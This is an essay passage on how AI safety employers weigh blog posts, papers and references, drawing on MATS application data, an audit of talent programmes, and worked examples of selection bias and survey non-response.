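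Nanda's advice seems to conflict with the MATS interviews, where references ranked above publications. Both can be right if public work gets an applicant noticed and a reference then persuades the employer. Nanda distrusts references mainly when he doesn't know the standards of the person giving them. He considers this one reason to join a programme like MATS, where the mentor may know the people hiring.

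MATS has an interest in that conclusion, because it provides supervised work and references. It also describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. The finding is still plausible, because a manager who has worked with somebody for three months has seen how that person handles a failed experiment, which a finished paper doesn't show.

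### What a post can show

A paper usually leaves out most of what happened during a project. The MATS interviewees wanted to know about a candidate's research taste, speed, communication and independence, and a series of posts can provide evidence of all four.

The bracket researcher might post a first result on Monday and say that it could be a coincidence. By Friday they might have switched off 20 other components, found that two of them also affect brackets, and posted a correction. The paper would report only the corrected claim. Someone who reads both posts learns how quickly the researcher works, which experiment they thought was most urgent, and how they react to being partly wrong.

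Researchers can also publish negative results as blog posts. Nanda has said that he often thinks well of people who release careful negative results and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are. A negative result on a forum may therefore help a candidate with an employer like Anthropic's interpretability team.

Employers can see from the comments on a blog post how its author handles criticism. If somebody points out a bug, a good author thanks them, reruns the experiment and corrects the post. Workshop authors rarely get the chance to show this. The drawback is that employers can also see a blogger's angry replies.

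Posts may become more useful as AI systems do more of the routine work. The MATS interviewees expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, and complained that junior engineers often accept AI-written code without questioning it. AISI already required applicants to its transparency team to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work. A polished paper doesn't show whether its author can do that, but in a post the author could describe, for example, how a coding agent switched off the wrong component and how they caught the mistake.

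A blog post won't help an applicant if it reads as if a chatbot wrote it. The analysis of MATS applications found that text flagged by the AI detector Pangram lowered applicants' chances, even though MATS had no explicit rule about it. LessWrong's moderators turn away so many newcomers for the same reason that getting a first post published there has become a small credential, though few recruiters outside the field will know that.

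Karma, LessWrong's vote total, is harder to interpret. A high score suggests that many readers found a post worthwhile, and votes from established users count for more. But a post about the politics of AI companies can reach far more people than a careful technical one, and a vote doesn't show that the reader checked the code. If fellowships began selecting on karma, applicants would start writing for votes, an example of Goodhart's law. Applicants are better off linking to one thoughtful exchange in the comments than quoting their karma.

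A paper is better evidence than blog posts that someone can finish a large project. AISI's red team asked for a substantial piece of research, and a recruiter can recognise one more easily in a complete paper than in a series of posts. A paper also helps with employers who don't read forums.

### Do papers predict good researchers?

MATS has some of the best data on this because it has both people's applications and records of how they did afterwards. For two of its cohorts, 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers had scored each applicant's publication record. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, that score was the best single predictor of whether a fellow went on to publish. A model combining all the application data ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't about three times in four. But the model was tested on the same fellows used to fit it, as few as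 21 in one cohort, so its true accuracy is probably lower.

People who have published tend to publish again, but an employer would rather know whether they are good to work with, and papers are weaker evidence of that. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme. All the application data together explained 8% of the variation in ratings among 57 fellows in one cohort, 34% among 67 in the next and 26% among 55 in the third. No single item was a strong predictor in all three. The overall analysis recommends continuing to score publications because they were the most consistent signal, but MATS had publication scores for only two of the cohorts.

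The coding test did worse. It predicted fairly well who got in, but its correlation with mentors' ratings was close to zero in three cohorts. One likely reason is that MATS rated only the people it had admitted. Someone who got in despite a poor test score must have impressed the selectors with something else, perhaps excellent research. So the test can look useless among those admitted even if it was informative about the whole applicant pool. The same effect could hide some of the value of papers, because people admitted without papers presumably had other strengths.

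Selectors' impressions are also unreliable. In one retrospective, a senior researcher compared first-impression ratings of 60 junior safety researchers with later ratings. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings moved a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts.

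### Why placements don't settle the question

Anthropic reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers and over 40% received full-time offers, but these figures don't show how many of the offers went to fellows with papers. If the shares were exactly 80% and 40%, up to half of the offers could have gone to fellows without one. Anthropic had also watched the fellows work for months, which gave it much better evidence of their ability than a publication would.

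Even if fellows with papers got more offers, the papers might have had no effect. Suppose that half of 100 fellows are strong. Among the strong fellows, 90% write a paper and 60% get an offer. Among the others, 70% write a paper and 20% get an offer. Suppose also that, within each group, having a paper doesn't change anyone's chances. Fellows with papers would still get offers more often (34 of 80, compared with 6 of 20 without papers), because a larger share of them are strong.

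| | With a paper | Without a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Strong fellows | 45, of whom 27 get offers | 5, of whom 3 get offers |
| Other fellows | 35, of whom 7 get offers | 15, of whom 3 get offers |
| Share with an offer | 34 ÷ 80 ≈ 43% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |

The fellows with papers do better only because more of them are strong.

Another problem is that successful alumni may be more likely to reply to surveys. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). The true figure for all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

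A later survey asked what MATS had done for its alumni. Of the 123 people who chose to answer in 2025, MATS counted 32 who mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Only about a third of the 33 respondents from the two most recent groups had published since the programme, yet the results table lists nearly all of them as working at AI safety organisations. This is weak evidence that many people get hired before a paper appears, because the written summary gives lower employment figures than the table.

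Publication counts mostly reflect how much time people have had to publish. MATS found at least one later publication for 26 of 42 fellows in cohort 6.0, who had about two years, but for only 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0, who had about six months. The cohort 9.0 fellows may well catch up.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a fellowship's cut-off score with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the fellowship helped. Programmes already have the scores, and many of the outcomes are public. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

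In the comments, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the fellowship mainly aims to speed up talented people's careers, and that a randomised trial would mean taking slightly weaker fellows when very powerful AI may be only a few years away. His objection to randomising admissions doesn't apply to studying past applicants, who have already been accepted or rejected.

A similar study could follow authors whose papers narrowly got into a workshop and authors whose papers narrowly missed. It would show how much acceptance helped, but many of the rejected authors would soon get into another workshop, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The study also wouldn't compare papers with blog posts.

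No published study seems to have compared otherwise similar candidates who presented the same research in different forms. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing hiring managers invented applications that describe the same experiment as a forum post, a preprint or a workshop paper, chosen at random, and asking which applicants they would interview. The managers would have to know that the applications were invented, so their answers might differ from their real decisions. But a few hundred ratings would still give applicants an estimate of how much the type of publication matters at the first screening.
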